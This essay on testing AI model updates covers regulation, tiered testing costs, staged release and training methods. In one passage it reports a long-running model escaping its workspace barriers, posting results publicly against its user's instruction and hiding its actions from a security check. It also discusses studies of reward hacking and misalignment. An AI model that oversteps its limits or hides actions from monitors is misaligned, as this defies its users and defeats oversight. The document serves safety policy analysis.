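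Crossing the threshold would not always lead to the right measurement either. For models without systemic risk, a modifier mostly has to document the modification and the new training data, so the cookery company could describe its recipes in full without mentioning medicine.

The threshold does not apply when a developer updates its own model. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing and reducing that risk. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also calls for an updated report when, for example, further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities. This comes closest to the rule under discussion, but it covers only systemic risks. Those might include dangerous medical advice to millions of people, but would not include a fondness for goblins.

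### Voluntary audits in the United States

The US federal approach relies on voluntary commitments. A presidential order from mid-2026 lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that federal legislation may follow. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) less generously described part of the terms as an instruction to the companies to police themselves.

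Much will depend on what auditors have to check, because they can confirm that a company followed its procedures without testing the model themselves. An auditor of the April 2025 update could have found that OpenAI had run all its planned tests, even though none of them measured sycophancy.

### What would it cost to test every update?

Developers make many small changes, and testing each one as thoroughly as a new model would be slow and expensive. They could sort updates into tiers and test some tiers more thoroughly than others. Sorting by the amount of training would repeat the problem with the European threshold, so the tiers proposed here depend on how many people an update will reach, what the model can do, and the results of a cheap first test.

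| Tier | Updates covered | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Every change to the parameters of a public model | 200 answers per model in each domain, enough to reveal a jump from 0.1% to 4% |
| Full comparison | Updates to widely used products, and anything the screen flags | 2,300 answers per model in each domain, enough to distinguish 1% from 2%, with a retest on new prompts |
| Extended review | New kinds of reward, and agents with access to live systems | The full comparison, plus auditing agents, replayed conversations and staged release |

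The full comparison covers the same 20 domains and 50 behaviours as the earlier calculation of false alarms. In the first round, the old model and the candidate each give 46,000 answers, or 92,000 together. If the judge can score ten behaviours at a time, it needs five calls per answer, or 460,000 calls in total.

That round would flag about 58 of the 1,000 comparisons, most of them by chance. For the retest, the developer adds a control model and gives all three models new prompts. If the flagged comparisons involve every domain, the retest needs another 138,000 answers. Scoring each flagged behaviour separately takes $58 \times 2{,}300 \times 3$, or about 400,000 more judge calls. The whole tier needs about 230,000 answers and 860,000 judge calls.

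At an assumed price of half a cent per answer and a quarter of a cent per judge call, this comes to about 3,300 dollars. The cost could easily be ten times as much if the models reason at length, or if the judge has a high error rate and the developer therefore needs more answers. Staff time probably costs more than either the answers or the judge calls, because people have to write good prompts for 20 domains, read the flagged answers and decide what to do about them.

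Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on how often updates go wrong. Let $p$ be the chance that an update has a harmful side effect, $d$ the chance that the tests catch it, and $L$ the extra loss if someone finds it only after release. Let $C$ be the cost of testing, $f$ the chance that the tests hold up a harmless update, and $D$ the cost of such a delay. Testing pays if

$$p\,d\,L > C + (1-p)\,f\,D$$

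Suppose testing an update costs 50,000 dollars, including staff time, and 2% of updates have a harmful side effect. The tests catch half of these, but also delay 5% of harmless updates, at a cost of 200,000 dollars each. Testing then pays if finding a harmful side effect after release would cost at least 6 million dollars more than finding it before. A product with hundreds of millions of users could lose that much quickly, while a cookery assistant with a few thousand users probably never would. All these figures are invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of the most important one, the share of updates that have a harmful side effect.

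The formula also gives a reason to require the tests. If late discovery would cost 20 million dollars but users would bear nine tenths of that, the developer would lose only 2 million. Skipping the tests would save the developer money but cause a net loss for the developer and users combined. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation shift some of the loss back to the developer, but a user who got bad medical advice may never learn that an update caused it.

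The objection about cost holds for small modifiers. A screen of 20 domains takes 8,000 answers and 40,000 judge calls, which cost 140 dollars at the same prices. Fine-tuning on 3 million tokens might cost 30 dollars. It's hard to justify making a shop owner spend several times the price of the training to test a model that only the shop's staff will use. A rule could exempt models with few users, or require the company that hosts the fine-tuning to screen its customers' models.

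### Is gradual release a better safeguard?

No list of 50 behaviours is complete, so some people put more trust in staged release. The developer starts with a few users, watches what happens and expands access only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked.

In the first half of 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it got past the barriers around its workspace and posted its results on a public site, although its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel. In another it hid what it was doing from an automated security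 check. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well over long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can stop it, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something the user would never have approved. Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account in July.

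This is good evidence that tests written in advance miss problems, though it concerns a new kind of model rather than a narrow change to an old one. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because the replays covered situations OpenAI already knew about and the model may not behave the same way twice.

OpenAI still calls evaluation before deployment essential, even with staged release. Its staged release worked because monitoring was in place from the start. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update was also a kind of staged release, and it failed because OpenAI was measuring whether users liked the answers.

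A small first stage doesn't keep all the consequences small. OpenAI quickly withdrew what the long-running model had published, but other people had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own work, which happened to be harmless. Andrš (2026) also warns, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, that a company can't assume an internal stage falls outside the law. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

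A test before release can catch large shifts, while a staged release can provide enough answers to detect smaller ones. If the cookery company, which gets a million medical questions a day, first released the new assistant to 1% of its users, they would ask 10,000 medical questions a day and get about 400 unsafe answers, compared with 10 from the old model. A test with 200 answers per model could have found a shift this large before release. If the rate had only doubled, from 1 to 2 per 1,000, detecting the change would take about 23,500 answers per model. The first stage would provide that many in less than three days, while adding about 10 unsafe answers a day. It would make sense to require a test for large shifts before anyone gets the model, and a measurement of smaller ones before each expansion. Both require someone at the company to count unsafe medical answers.

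### Can training prevent the spread instead?

If developers could keep a change within its intended domain, they would have less reason to look for it elsewhere. In experiments, penalizing changes outside that domain kept goblins and bad medical advice mostly where the researchers wanted them, and training only the last layers lowered the rate of unsafe answers in other domains. Betley and colleagues cite work in which researchers substantially reduced misalignment by suppressing the internal directions linked to it during fine-tuning.

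Inoculation prompting requires changing only the prompts. During training, they openly ask for or permit the unwanted behaviour, and the request is left out when the model is in use. This is meant to tie the behaviour to the instruction instead of to the assistant's general character. In the reward-hacking study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a line presenting the hacks as acceptable cut the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the models still cheated almost all the time.

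The rest can be hard to see, because harmless prompts that resemble the one from training can bring the misalignment back, as Dubiński and colleagues found. Clarke and colleagues' mixed training left misalignment rates of 4.5% under an ordinary prompt and 15.7% under the inoculation prompt. If 1% of users wrote prompts similar enough to bring out the higher rate, the average over all users would be

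$$0.99 \times 4.5\% + 0.01 \times 15.7\% \approx 4.6\%$$

A test on a random sample of prompts would hardly detect the difference. Permitting the cheating also did little to contain it in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

Model spec midtraining takes place earlier, between pretraining and the usual post-training. A model spec is a developer's written description of how its assistant should behave. The developer trains the model on documents that explain the spec and the reasons behind it, so that later examples of good conduct will strengthen the intended principles instead of an accidental habit.

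Indirect evidence suggests that this can work. Hahm and colleagues' documents about Ducky shaped what the model learned from later answers about science, and a developer could use the same mechanism for good ends. Tice and colleagues' descriptions of well-behaved AI systems improved the assistant, but the benefit disappeared after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Training on written principles doesn't guarantee good actions either, since two of the three models that Khursheed and colleagues trained on constitutions became somewhat more harmful as agents.

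Prevention can still justify lighter testing. If it cut the share of harmful updates from 2% to 0.5% in the earlier example, a full comparison would pay for itself only if late discovery cost about 24 million dollars more than early discovery, instead of 6 million. The developer would first need to test updates made with the method to confirm that the share had fallen. The tests would also have to cover the situations where the method tends to leave some unwanted behavior. After inoculation prompting, for instance, they should include system prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt without asking for anything bad.
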